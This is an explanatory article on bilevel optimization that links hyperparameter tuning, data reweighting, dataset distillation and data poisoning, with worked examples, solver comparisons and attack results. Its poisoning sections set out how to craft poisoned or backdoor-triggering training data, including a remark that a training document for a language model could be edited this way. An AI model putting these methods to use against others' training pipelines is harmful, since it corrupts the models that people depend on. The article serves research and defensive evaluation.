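# The optimization methods shared by data poisoning, hyperparameter tuning and dataset distillation

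## One problem with four uses

Bilevel optimization is the branch of mathematical optimization that deals with nested problems, in which solving the upper problem requires solving the lower one (*An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, 2023). In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) trace the idea to von Stackelberg's 1934 work in economics, in which a leader acts first and a follower then responds as well as possible. In machine learning, the follower is usually a training algorithm. The leader chooses the algorithm's training data and settings, the algorithm produces a model, and the leader judges that model by a separate standard.

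Four areas of research fit this description. In hyperparameter tuning, an engineer adjusts the training settings so that the model does well on new data. In data reweighting, the engineer decides how much each training example should count. In dataset distillation, a researcher creates a few artificial examples that can stand in for a large dataset. In data poisoning, an attacker adds corrupted examples to someone else's training data so that the model fails, either generally or in a chosen way. The attacker's problem has the same mathematical form as the engineer's, but with a different variable to optimize and sometimes the opposite sign on the objective. A faster method for any of these tasks may therefore also work for the others.

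### Training as the inner problem

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A loss function scores the model's output on an example, with higher scores for worse answers, and training looks for parameters that make the total loss over the training set small. Most training does this by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats, often tens of thousands of times. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes as each parameter changes, and it describes the curvature of the loss. A model with a million parameters has a gradient of a million numbers and a Hessian of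 a trillion, so nobody writes out the full Hessian of a large model.

Training takes a good deal for granted: which examples to use, how much each one counts, how heavily to penalize large parameters. Let u stand for whichever of these somebody wants to choose (the outer variable), and let U be the set of choices open to them. With L for the training loss and F for the separate standard, the general bilevel problem has two lines:

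Inner problem: θ*(u) is the θ that minimizes L(θ, u).

Outer problem: choose u in U to minimize F(θ*(u), u).

The hypergradient is the gradient of the outer objective F with respect to u, taken through training. Each entry is the rate at which F would change if one component of u were changed slightly and the model retrained from scratch. Measuring these rates by retraining would take at least one extra run per component, which is impractical when u has thousands of components. Computing the hypergradient gives all the rates at once. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) call it the metagradient in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*.

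The first line of the formula is an idealization, because neural network training rarely reaches a minimum. In *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) therefore evaluate the outer loss at the state the optimizer reaches after T steps. Engstrom and colleagues similarly treat training as a function that takes a setup and returns a finished model. A solver that uses the minimum can ignore how training got there. Using T steps means accounting for every step, but it gives the hypergradient of the model that training actually produces.

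F usually needs its own data. A validation set consists of examples that the engineer keeps out of training and uses only to judge the result. One is needed, for example, to choose the strength of regularization, the penalty on large parameters. A weaker penalty always lets the model fit its training data at least as well, so an engineer who judged the penalty on that data would always remove it. Franceschi and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that regularization strengths call for a separate validation set, whereas optimizer settings such as momentum may not need one.

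### Filling in the formula

Each of the four uses is the general problem with a specific choice of u and F. Poisoning has two rows in the table because attackers have different goals.

| Use | Outer variable u | Outer objective F | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Regularization strengths, learning rates | Loss on a validation set | Minimize |
| Data reweighting | One weight per training example or data source | Loss on a small trusted set | Minimize |
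| Dataset distillation | The content of a few synthetic examples | Loss on the original training set | Minimize |
| Availability poisoning | The content of the attacker's examples | Loss on clean data | Maximize |
| Targeted poisoning | The content of the attacker's examples | Loss on chosen inputs, scored against the attacker's preferred answer | Minimize |

Tuning is the most familiar case. A hyperparameter is a setting that the model does not learn during training, and engineers have traditionally found good values by trying a grid of them. Franceschi and colleagues note that grids become impractical as the number of hyperparameters grows, and that search methods which build a statistical model of the results had handled a few hundred. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) reports using gradients to tune thousands at once, including detailed learning-rate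 schedules and a separate preprocessing setting for each pixel. With so many settings, the distinction between a setting and a piece of data starts to look arbitrary, and the weight on a single training example is another hyperparameter.

Reweighting has a standard test problem, data hypercleaning, which Franceschi and colleagues introduced. Suppose a dataset contains many wrong labels and there is time to check only some of them. The checked examples become the validation set. The unchecked ones become the training set, and each gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its loss ℓᵢ:

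Choose w to minimize the validation loss of θ*(w), where θ*(w) minimizes Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

An example with a wrong label tends to pull the parameters away from values that suit the checked examples. Its hypergradient is then positive, and its weight falls. Franceschi and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 5,000 training and 5,000 validation images, after corrupting the labels of 2,500 training images. They capped the sum of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. They then discarded the examples with zero weight and trained a linear classifier on the remaining examples and the validation images. Its test accuracy was between 90.00% and 90.09%, depending on the cap. Training on everything, wrong labels included, gave 87.74%, and training with perfect knowledge of which labels were wrong gave 90.46%, so hypercleaning closed more than four fifths of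 the gap. It also identified the corrupted examples with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, at best 1) of 0.91 to 0.92. It discarded mainly corrupted images at first and later some clean ones too, but test accuracy kept rising.

These numbers come from a favorable setting, since half of the data was known to be clean. Franceschi and colleagues acknowledge that this setup may not be realistic. Their comparison also lacks a model trained only on the 5,000 checked images, which would show how much the recovered examples add. Liao and colleagues include that baseline in their version of the task.

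Hypercleaning has nonetheless remained the common benchmark for bilevel methods. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) uses it with 5,000 data weights and a classifier of 7,850 parameters, and *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) still uses the problem in nearly its original form. Liao and colleagues, who consider a linear model on MNIST far from practice, applied hypercleaning to color photographs with an 18-layer network and to text with the language model BERT. Reweighting is also used well beyond this benchmark. According to *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025), a method called ScaleBiO has learned data weights for language models at the scale of billions of tokens, the word fragments such models train on.

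In dataset distillation, the outer variable is the training data. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, optimize the pixels of a few synthetic images, along with a learning rate, so that a network trained on those images has a low loss on the full real training set. In their simplest version, the inner problem is a single step of gradient descent. Training on ten images, one per digit, brought a network to 94% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99% for the full 60,000 images. The synthetic images need not resemble real ones, and those made for one particular set of initial weights often look like noise. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on hyperparameter tuning also sent errors backward through the steps of training.

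Papers do not always use these names consistently. *Iteration Complexity of Frank-Wolfe and Its Variants for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses "data distillation" for a task that gives real training examples weights between 0 and 1, which must add up to a fixed budget. The task involves no synthetic examples, and its formula is the same as that of hypercleaning except for the budget and a regularization term.

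Wang and colleagues turned their distiller into a poisoning attack by changing only the outer objective. They scored the network as if every image in one category belonged to another, left the other labels unchanged, and ran the same optimization over 2,000 already trained networks. A single gradient step on the resulting images made networks outside that group misclassify the attacked category while staying accurate on the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this worked clearly better than using real images with false labels. On MNIST, some of the simple alternatives did about as well, so the optimization is not always worth the extra computation.

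*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) describes a defender and an attacker whose objectives differ only in sign. The defender picks the regularization strength and steps down the hypergradient to lower the loss on a validation set, while the attacker picks the poisoned points and steps up the hypergradient to raise the same loss.

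### Kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning, also called untargeted or indiscriminate poisoning, lowers a model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only on chosen inputs. A backdoor is a behavior that the model learns from poisoned data and displays only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) sorts attacks by these goals and, separately, by what the attacker alters: the labels, the inputs, or both. Attacks that alter only the inputs, called "clean-label" attacks, are harder to spot because each example keeps its original label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) argues that data poisoning in general is a bilevel problem and that methods which look different are heuristics for solving it. Backdoors fit the same form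 if F is evaluated on inputs that carry the trigger.

### Two data points, worked in full

A model with one parameter is enough to see all four uses at once. The model outputs the number θ. It has two training labels, y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 3, with weights w₁ = w₂ = 1, and a regularization strength λ = 1. The two losses are

L = ½ w₁(θ − y₁)² + ½ w₂(θ − y₂)² + ½ λθ²

F = ½ (θ − 2)².

The outer loss would be lowest if the output were 2. A distiller would also want 2, because the unweighted loss on the two original points, ½(θ − 1)² + ½(θ − 3)², equals (θ − 2)² + 1, which is lowest at θ = 2.

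At the trained optimum the slope of L is zero: w₁(θ − y₁) + w₂(θ − y₂) + λθ = 0. Solving for θ gives

θ* = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + λ) = 4/3.

The penalty has dragged the model below 2, and the outer loss is 2/9. The slope of F at that point is θ* − 2 = −2/3, so raising θ a little would help. By the chain rule, each hypergradient is this −2/3 multiplied by the rate at which θ* moves when the outer variable in question increases. Differentiating the formula for θ* gives the rates:

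| Outer variable | Rate at which θ* moves | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|
| λ | −θ*/3 = −4/9 | 8/27 |
| w₁ | (y₁ − θ*)/3 = −1/9 | 2/27 |
| w₂ | (y₂ − θ*)/3 = 5/9 | −10/27 |
| y₁ or y₂ | 1/3 | −2/9 |

The 3 in every denominator is w₁ + w₂ + λ, the second derivative of L, which is the Hessian when there is only one parameter. Every row contains the factor −2/3 and a division by 3, so one can compute the quotient −2/9 once and reuse it for any outer variable. In a model with many parameters, that quotient becomes an inverse-Hessian-vector product, the solution of a linear system whose matrix is the Hessian.

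The entry for λ is positive, so the tuner lowers λ. Going from 1 to 0.9 should reduce F by about 0.0296, and retraining confirms this to four decimals. The prediction fails for larger changes. Lowering λ to 0 gives a predicted reduction of 8/27, but F starts at only 2/9. The actual result at λ = 0 is θ* = 2 and F = 0.

The reweighter favors the second point, whose entry is negative and five times as large as the first point's. If weights cannot exceed 1, w₂ is already at its limit, and the best remaining move is to cut w₁ to zero, which gives θ* = 3/2 and F = 1/8. This removes the first point as if it were mislabeled, although nothing is wrong with it. Removing it only offsets a penalty that was too strong, so a low learned weight is weak evidence of a bad label.

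The distiller replaces the two real points with a single synthetic point of weight 1 and gives it a higher label than any real example has. Since θ* is half of that label, a label of 4 produces the ideal model.

The poisoner computes the same hypergradient, −2/9 for each label, but moves the labels in the opposite direction to increase F. If the poisoner can change only one label, by at most 1, lowering either label by 1 gives θ* = 1 and F = 1/2, more than twice the starting value. An attacker who wants a particular output would change the target of F instead of its sign. To make the model output 1, the attacker minimizes ½(θ − 1)², finds a hypergradient of +1/9 for each label, and lowers the labels by gradient descent.

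*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) contains a full-scale version of a similar attack. The attacker perturbs the numerical labels of a regression model's real training points, within a budget, to maximize the loss on a known, clean validation set. The attack also worsened the model's performance on a separate test set not used in the optimization.

### What the attacker does not control

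The poisoner in the example had full knowledge of the model and exact control over a label, but real attackers face constraints that the tuner and the distiller do not.

One difference is the poison budget. In Engstrom and colleagues' version, the attacker may change at most a fraction ε of the n training examples and aims to raise the expected loss on data the attacker has never seen. The tuner can change every setting, and the distiller writes the entire training set.

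The poisoned data must also stay within set limits. Goldblum and colleagues define a set of permissible poisons, such as images in which no pixel differs from a clean original by more than a small amount. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues move their points back into a feasible region after each step up the hypergradient, and they fix the labels in advance so that they optimize only the inputs. Dataset distillation can change pixels without these limits to reduce the loss.

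The third difference is probably the attacker's biggest handicap. The victim does the training, with an architecture, a random starting point and an order of examples that the attacker may not know, and may well retune λ after the data has been poisoned. The attacker therefore has to optimize against a surrogate model and hope that the result transfers. Wang and colleagues' distillation results suggest how much accuracy this can lose. With 100 synthetic images, they reached 96.6% accuracy on MNIST and 54.0% on CIFAR-10 when the starting network was known, but only 79.5% and 36.8% when starting networks were drawn at random. A distiller can avoid that loss by publishing the starting network with the images, which an attacker can't do.

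Poisoning researchers often assume that the attacker does not face these difficulties. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues study the worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data, the loss function and the model. Such results overstate what an outsider could do. They can also understate the worst case, because the bilevel problem is in general non-convex and strongly NP-hard, so following the hypergradient may lead to a suboptimal solution.

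### Families of solver

Implicit differentiation starts from the fact that the slopes of the training loss are zero at the trained optimum, and works out how the optimum must shift to keep them at zero when u changes. In the two-point example, this meant dividing by 3. For a real network, the division becomes a linear system with as many unknowns as the network has parameters.

Unrolling differentiates through the training steps. It doesn't require training to reach an optimum, but its memory use and computation grow with the number of steps. Truncated versions reduce both by differentiating through only a few steps.

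Penalty methods merge the two levels into a single problem and penalize parameters that fail to minimize the training loss. Liao and colleagues call these value-function methods. They point out that the methods avoid second derivatives but require extra variables and constraints, and they consider the methods' behavior at large scale less clear.

Surrogate objectives replace the nested problem with an easier one. For example, an attacker can craft poisons whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's loss. Goldblum and colleagues explain that when the two gradients align, the victim's ordinary training steps on the poisons also reduce the attacker's loss.

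## Implicit differentiation at the trained optimum

Implicit differentiation relies only on the gradient of the training loss being zero at the trained optimum, so it needs no record of the training steps.

Write g(θ, u) for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters. For every setup u near the current one, g(θ*(u), u) = 0. A small change in u alters g directly, because u appears in the training loss, and indirectly, because θ* moves. The total must stay at zero, so the two effects cancel:

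H · (dθ*/du) + M = 0.

H is the Hessian. M is the table of mixed second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes when a component of u changes and the parameters stay fixed. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives dθ*/du = −H⁻¹M, and the chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

dF/du = ∂F/∂u − Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇F.

∇F is the gradient of the outer objective with respect to the parameters, and Mᵀ is the transpose of M. The term ∂F/∂u accounts for any direct dependence of the outer objective on u. It is usually zero, because the setup affects the outer loss only through the trained model. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, call such problems "pure-response" and note that methods that follow only the direct term make no progress on them.

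The order of multiplication affects how much computation and memory are needed. The matrix dθ*/du has a row for every parameter and a column for every outer variable, so with a million parameters and a thousand outer variables it would have a billion entries. Solving Hv = ∇F for the single vector v, the inverse-Hessian-vector product, and then computing −Mᵀv takes far less of both.

In the two-point example, H = 3 and ∇F = −2/3, so v = −2/9. For the regularization strength λ, M = θ* = 4/3, and the hypergradient is −(4/3)(−2/9) = 8/27. For the weight w₂, M = θ* − y₂ = −5/3, which gives −10/27. For the label y₁, M = −1, which gives −2/9. These values match the ones found earlier by differentiating an explicit formula for θ*. H and M also exist for neural networks, which have no such formula.

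### Influence functions

Let the outer variable be wᵢ, the weight of training example i. The training loss contains the term wᵢℓᵢ, so M is ∇ℓᵢ, the gradient of that example's loss at the trained optimum, and the formula becomes

dF/dwᵢ = −∇ℓᵢᵀ H⁻¹ ∇F.

This is the influence function of example i on F. To find which training examples contributed to a model's answer, a researcher sets F to the loss on that answer and computes the formula once per example. Someone cleaning a dataset computes the same quantity, changes the weights slightly and repeats. If the outer variable is the content of an example instead of its weight, M becomes the rate at which ∇ℓᵢ changes with that content. A poisoner can use the result to choose how to edit the example, which could be a document that a language model trains on.

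Deleting an example means lowering its weight from 1 to 0, so the influence function predicts that F will change by minus dF/dwᵢ. In the two-point example, it predicts that deleting the first point will lower F by 0.074, and retraining without that point lowers F by 0.097. It predicts that deleting the second point will raise F by 0.370, but retraining raises F by 0.903. The estimate is poor because each point supplies a third of the total curvature, which makes deletion a large change. One example among 60,000 usually matters much less. A poisoner who controls several percent of the data also makes a large change, and therefore has to recompute the hypergradient as the poisons move.

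### From hyperparameters to support vector machines

Bengio (2000), in *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, used this approach to tune several hyperparameters at once. For quadratic training losses, he backpropagated the gradient through a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of solving linear systems. For other losses, he derived the hypergradient from the implicit function theorem, the general result behind the derivation above. The number of operations needed to invert the Hessian exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A model with a million parameters needs on the order of 10¹⁸ operations for each hypergradient, so the exact method suits only small models.

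Poisoning researchers reached the same idea from different earlier work. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) builds on a 2001 technique by Cauwenberghs and Poggio for updating a support vector machine when new data arrives, and does not cite Bengio.

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary, surrounded by a margin that training points should stay outside. Some points lie exactly on the edge of the margin, some violate it, and the rest lie beyond it and don't affect the boundary. At the optimum, the points on the edge must have a fixed score. If the attacker moves a poisoned point slightly, the machine must adjust to keep those scores fixed. Differentiating this requirement gives a linear system that a computer can solve exactly, with about as many unknowns as there are points on the edge.

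The attacker takes a real example from one class and flips its label. They then train the support vector machine, compute the hypergradient of the validation loss with respect to the example's pixels, move the example a small fixed distance along that gradient, and repeat until the loss stops rising. The steps must be small because the formula holds only while no training point crosses from one group to another. If the poisoned point is correctly classified under its flipped label and lies outside the margin, it no longer affects the model and the attack stalls.

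Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a single random label flip, which did much less damage on its own. Optimization made the images look more like the other class. For example, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. The poisoned image was only about 1% of the training set, but the set was tiny, and results varied considerably between runs when the attack used more points. Biggio and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training data, which they describe as generally unrealistic, and controls the labels.

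Goldblum and colleagues group two later works, Mei and Zhu (2015) and Koh and Liang (2017), with the early attacks that require an exact solution to the inner problem. Mei and Zhu proved that the bilevel approach yields optimal training-set attacks on simple models. Koh and Liang approached poisoning through influence functions. Several later attacks on neural networks avoid the inverse Hessian, either by differentiating through training steps or by matching gradients. Methods that keep the implicit formula need an approximation of the inverse that takes little compute.

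### Approximating the inverse

None of the practical methods builds the Hessian. Automatic differentiation, the technique software uses to compute gradients, can also multiply the Hessian by a given vector, which takes roughly as much compute as a gradient. The solvers differ in how many of these products they need and how much curvature they ignore.

Conjugate gradient solves Hv = ∇F by finding the v that minimizes ½vᵀHv − vᵀ∇F. Each iteration uses one Hessian-vector product and searches in a direction chosen to preserve the progress of earlier iterations. The method relies on the loss having no directions of negative curvature, but the loss of a partly trained network often has some.

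The Neumann series replaces the inverse with a sum:

H⁻¹ = α [I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …],

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small step size. In the two-point example, H = 3. With α = 0.1, each term is 0.7 times the one before. Three terms recover 66% of the true inverse, and ten terms recover 97%. With α = 1, each term is −2 times the one before, and the sum never settles, which illustrates why Lorraine and colleagues consider the scaling by α essential.

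Real networks have steep and flat directions at the same time, and the steepest one limits α. If a second direction has a curvature of 0.003 and α is still 0.1, ten terms recover only 0.3% of the inverse of that curvature. The trained parameters also move furthest along flat directions when the setup changes, so a short series can miss the largest part of the answer. Conjugate gradient slows down on such ill-conditioned systems too.

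Lorraine and colleagues proved that a truncated Neumann series gives the same result as differentiating through an equal number of further training steps taken at the optimum. The Neumann series needs less memory because the parameters do not change at the optimum, so one copy serves for every term, whereas ordinary unrolling stores a copy for each step.

The option that needs the least computation replaces H with the identity matrix, so v is ∇F. In the two-point example, this gives −2/3 instead of the correct −2/9. The sign is right, and a smaller step would correct the size. With many parameters, however, the component of ∇F in each direction must be divided by the curvature in that direction. Using the identity omits this division, so the hypergradient may point the wrong way. Several well-known methods, including SAMA, a 2023 method for large models, use this approximation despite the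 error because it is fast.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, keeps part of the curvature without needing many iterations. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is closely related but has no negative curvature, and it ignores interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has a trillion entries. KFAC approximates this block with two matrices, A and B, of a million entries each. A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and B describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The approximation treats the two kinds of variation as unrelated. To apply the inverse, the solver arranges the layer's part of ∇F as a matrix V and computes B⁻¹VA⁻¹. Before inverting A and B, it adds a small multiple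 of the identity to each. This step, called damping, keeps nearly flat directions from producing enormous values.

### Tuning millions of hyperparameters

Lorraine and colleagues cite Bengio and use his formula, but replace exact inversion with the Neumann series. They review work on tuning, meta-learning and recurrent networks but do not discuss poisoning. Their algorithm alternates several ordinary training steps with one step down the hypergradient, so it tunes the hyperparameters during a single training run.

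To test the algorithm at scale, they gave every weight in a network its own regularization strength and trained on just 50 images, with 50 more for validation. For AlexNet, an image classifier, this produced more than 50 million hyperparameters. The algorithm reached 100% accuracy on the validation images but much lower accuracy on the test set. It can evidently optimize that many hyperparameters, but with so many outer variables it can overfit the validation set. The same should apply to an attacker who optimizes poisons against a small sample of clean data. Biggio and colleagues saw a mild form of this, with higher error on the attacker's validation set than on test data.

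They then used the same solver for dataset distillation, treating each pixel of a synthetic image as a hyperparameter. With one image per class, this gave 7,840 hyperparameters for MNIST and about 300,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The MNIST images were recognizable digits, but the CIFAR images showed little more than average colors.

A third experiment compared the approximations. The outer variables were the 6,659 parameters of a small network that alters the training images of an 18-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. Without tuning, test accuracy was 92.6%. The identity approximation raised it to 94.1%, three Neumann terms to 94.6%, and three steps of unrolling to 94.7%. Conjugate gradient was unstable and did no better than the identity. Most of the gain therefore came from using any hypergradient, and including curvature added about half a point.

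Results for a language model also suggest that adding many more hyperparameters may help little. Lorraine and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of text network, and measured how well it predicted text using perplexity, where lower is better. With seven hyperparameters, their method reached a test perplexity of 66.40 in 18,500 seconds, while Bayesian optimization, a standard search method, reached 69.29 in 100,000 seconds. Using 1.7 million hyperparameters improved their method's score only to 66.14.

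### One solver for cleaning, reweighting and poisoning

Lorraine and colleagues mentioned KFAC as a possible solver but did not use it. Liao and colleagues, who cite them, built their method around it. Liao and colleagues do not cite Bengio, Biggio and colleagues, or Koh and Liang, but they were encouraged by a 2023 study in which Grosse and others used KFAC to compute influence functions for language models. Bilevel optimization is more demanding for a solver than influence functions are, because every outer step needs a new inverse-Hessian-vector product.

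Their first test measures the error of each approximate inverse on linear regression with 100 random examples, where they could compute the true inverse. The table gives the relative error in the worst direction, after the best overall rescaling.

| Solver | 10 parameters | 100 parameters | 500 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFAC | 0.0076 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| Neumann, 3 terms | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
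| Neumann, 20 terms | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.24 |
| Neumann, 50 terms | 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.14 |
| Conjugate gradient, 3 iterations | 0.0011 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Conjugate gradient, 5 iterations | 0.00063 | 0.0077 | 0.20 |
| Conjugate gradient, 10 iterations | 0.00063 | 0.00087 | 0.078 |
| Identity | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

KFAC's structure matches the Hessian exactly for linear regression with a squared loss, so its constant error in this test doesn't show how well it would approximate the Hessian of a deep network. Ten iterations of conjugate gradient give a smaller error than KFAC at 100 parameters, but ten times KFAC's error at 500. At 500 parameters, using three Neumann terms is less accurate than ignoring curvature.

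Liao and colleagues replaced only the solver in three existing implicit methods and tested them on hypercleaning with CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer network. All three converged faster with the new solver, both per iteration and in total time. The advantage was smaller on a linear model and a three-layer network. Recomputing the KFAC factors every ten steps instead of every step cut the time per iteration from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds but raised the best test loss from 1.24 to 1.35.

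Liao and colleagues also cleaned three noisily labeled text datasets with BERT, which has 110 million parameters. On TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, training the whole model with KFAC gave 63.7% accuracy in 1,988 seconds. Conjugate gradient gave 62.8% in 4,610 seconds, and ten Neumann terms gave 61.5% in 8,729 seconds. SAMA was the fastest at 1,039 seconds, but its accuracy of 59.8% was slightly below the baseline's 60.6%. KFAC's lead in accuracy over conjugate gradient is within the variation between runs, so its time saving is better supported. KFAC reached a much higher 77.6% when only the last layer was trainable. They suggest that a smaller inner problem makes the hypergradient more stable.

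In reweighting, a small auxiliary network assigns each example a weight based on its training loss, and the outer problem tunes that network. Liao and colleagues tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes had far fewer images than others. KFAC had the highest accuracy in eight of ten settings, beating SAMA by 0.2 to 1.1 points in those eight. They associate the gains on CIFAR-100 with severe imbalance, but the 1.1-point gain occurred at the mildest imbalance, and KFAC was slightly behind at the most severe. A similar network weighted the additional pretraining text for RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. KFAC scored highest on three of four tasks, but had a clear lead on only one, where it scored 85.0 against 84.0 for the next best method.

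**Poisoning.** Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) applied implicit hypergradients to availability poisoning of neural networks in their TGDA attack. Liao and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that one, follow its procedure. A generator network turns random noise into poisoned examples. The attacker updates a surrogate classifier 20 times for each update of the generator, and at the end a victim classifier trains on the clean and poisoned data together. The next table shows how many points of accuracy the victim lost at a poison budget of 3%, with the attacker's computing time in parentheses. BOME is a penalty method, and label flipping gives real examples wrong labels by a fixed rule.

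| Victim | Clean accuracy | TGDA, original solver | TGDA with KFAC | BOME | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) | 1.52 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 98.02% | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) | 0.17 |

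The new solver made the attack 1.7 to 2.7 times as damaging, with less computation. The goal, budget and victims were the same, so the modest losses under the original solver were partly due to poor hypergradients, not robust models. The KFAC figures are still only lower bounds on the damage possible with a 3% budget. Liao and colleagues interpret the smaller losses of the two neural networks as a sign that complex models are less vulnerable. That may be true, but a weaker attack could produce the same pattern, because KFAC is less exact for those networks and their inner problems are harder to solve.

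**Unlearnable examples** are made by adding small perturbations to every image in a dataset so that models trained on it perform badly on clean images. Someone might do this for protection, for instance to stop others from training on personal photographs. Liao and colleagues optimized the perturbations for CIFAR-10 against a small convolutional network, then trained that kind of network and an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, on the perturbed images. Lower accuracy on clean images means the perturbations are more effective.

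| Method | ResNet-18 accuracy | Small network accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 92.36% | 86.89% | – |
| Implicit, Neumann series (stocBiO) | 84.92% | 75.13% | 6.7 h |
| Implicit, conjugate gradient | 78.23% | 57.32% | 11.5 h |
| BOME | 48.09% | 26.34% | 2.2 h |
| Implicit, KFAC | 42.33% | 22.96% | 3.8 h |
| Error minimization | 32.71% | 21.83% | under 0.5 h |

KFAC was the best of the bilevel solvers, but error minimization outperformed them all in a fraction of the time. It finds perturbations that make the training loss small, so the model has little left to learn from the images, without computing how retraining would affect clean accuracy. Liao and colleagues allowed fairly large perturbations, up to 25 levels on the 255-level scale of pixel brightness, because most of the bilevel methods failed below that limit.

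### Whether linear classifiers need bilevel optimization

Cinà and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, object that an attacker can poison a linear classifier without bilevel optimization. Experiments by Biggio and colleagues offer some support. When they attacked a linear support vector machine on artificial two-dimensional data, the error kept growing as the poisoned point moved outward, and following the hypergradient took it to a corner of the permitted region. If the best poisons for a linear model lie at the edge of that region, a much simpler rule might find them.

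However, simple rules do not all work equally well. In the logistic regression experiment by Liao and colleagues, the victim lost 1.52 points to label flipping and 5.40 to the KFAC attack. This only partly answers Cinà and colleagues, because label flipping is about the crudest rule available and a better one might match the KFAC attack. Computing time is also a weak argument against the bilevel method here, because the inverse is easiest to compute for linear models, and the KFAC attack on logistic regression took 0.4 hours.

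The objection concerns linear models, and label flipping had almost no effect on the two neural networks. But the success of error minimization shows that bilevel optimization can be unnecessary for neural networks as well, at least when the attacker can alter every training image. When the attacker can poison only 3% of the training set, nearly all of the data is clean, and accurately predicting how training responds to the poisons is probably more useful. Bilevel attacks are also useful in evaluation, as a benchmark for how much more damage is possible than a rule that needs less computation achieves.

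### Where the formula fails

The derivation assumes a locally unique optimum, which requires an invertible Hessian. Suppose the model in the two-point example had two parameters and its output were θ₁ + θ₂, with no regularization. Every pair with the same sum would fit the data equally well, and the Hessian would have no inverse. If the outer objective depended on θ₁ alone, one training setup could produce many different outer losses. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* notes that the outer objective can even be discontinuous in such cases, and its remedy includes a penalty on the squared size of the inner variables. Damping does something similar inside a solver. Both make the solution unique by slightly changing the problem.

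The formula also requires training to reach the optimum, which rarely happens with neural networks. Liao and colleagues take ten training steps per outer step in most of their experiments and apply the formula to the resulting parameters. In the two-point example, if training stopped at θ = 1 instead of 4/3, the hypergradient for λ would be 1/3 instead of 8/27, a minor error. If training started from a high value and stopped at θ = 2.5, the hypergradient would be −5/12, which has the wrong sign. A tuner would then strengthen the penalty, although the fully trained model needs a weaker one. An attacker faces the same risk if the surrogate model has trained for less time than the victim model.

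Implicit differentiation cannot tune some outer variables. A discrete choice, such as the number of units in a layer, has no gradient unless the designer first replaces it with a continuous version. A learning rate is continuous, but it affects the path of training and not the location of the optimum. Its M is therefore zero, and so is its implicit hypergradient, even if the learning rate strongly affects a network that stops training early. Tuning it by gradient requires differentiating through the training steps.

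## Differentiating through the whole training run

Unrolling treats a training run as one long calculation and differentiates through every step. This gives a hypergradient for anything that affects the path of training, including the learning rate.

Let sₜ be the state of training after step t. It contains the parameters and anything else that the optimizer keeps from one step to the next, such as a running average of past gradients. Each step computes a new state from the previous state and the outer variable:

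sₜ = Φₜ(sₜ₋₁, u).

A small change in u affects the result of every step, and later steps carry each change forward. Two matrices describe these effects. Bₜ is the derivative of sₜ with respect to u, with the previous state held fixed, and Aₜ is the derivative of sₜ with respect to the previous state, with u held fixed. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, if u appears in the training loss, Aₜ = I − ηH and Bₜ = −ηM, where H and M are the second derivatives from the implicit formula, evaluated at the parameters just before step t.

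### The backward recurrence

The calculation starts at the end of training and works toward the beginning. It keeps a vector a with one entry for each number in the state:

1. Set a to ∇F at the final state.
2. For each step t, from the last to the first, add Bₜᵀa to the hypergradient, then replace a with Aₜᵀa.

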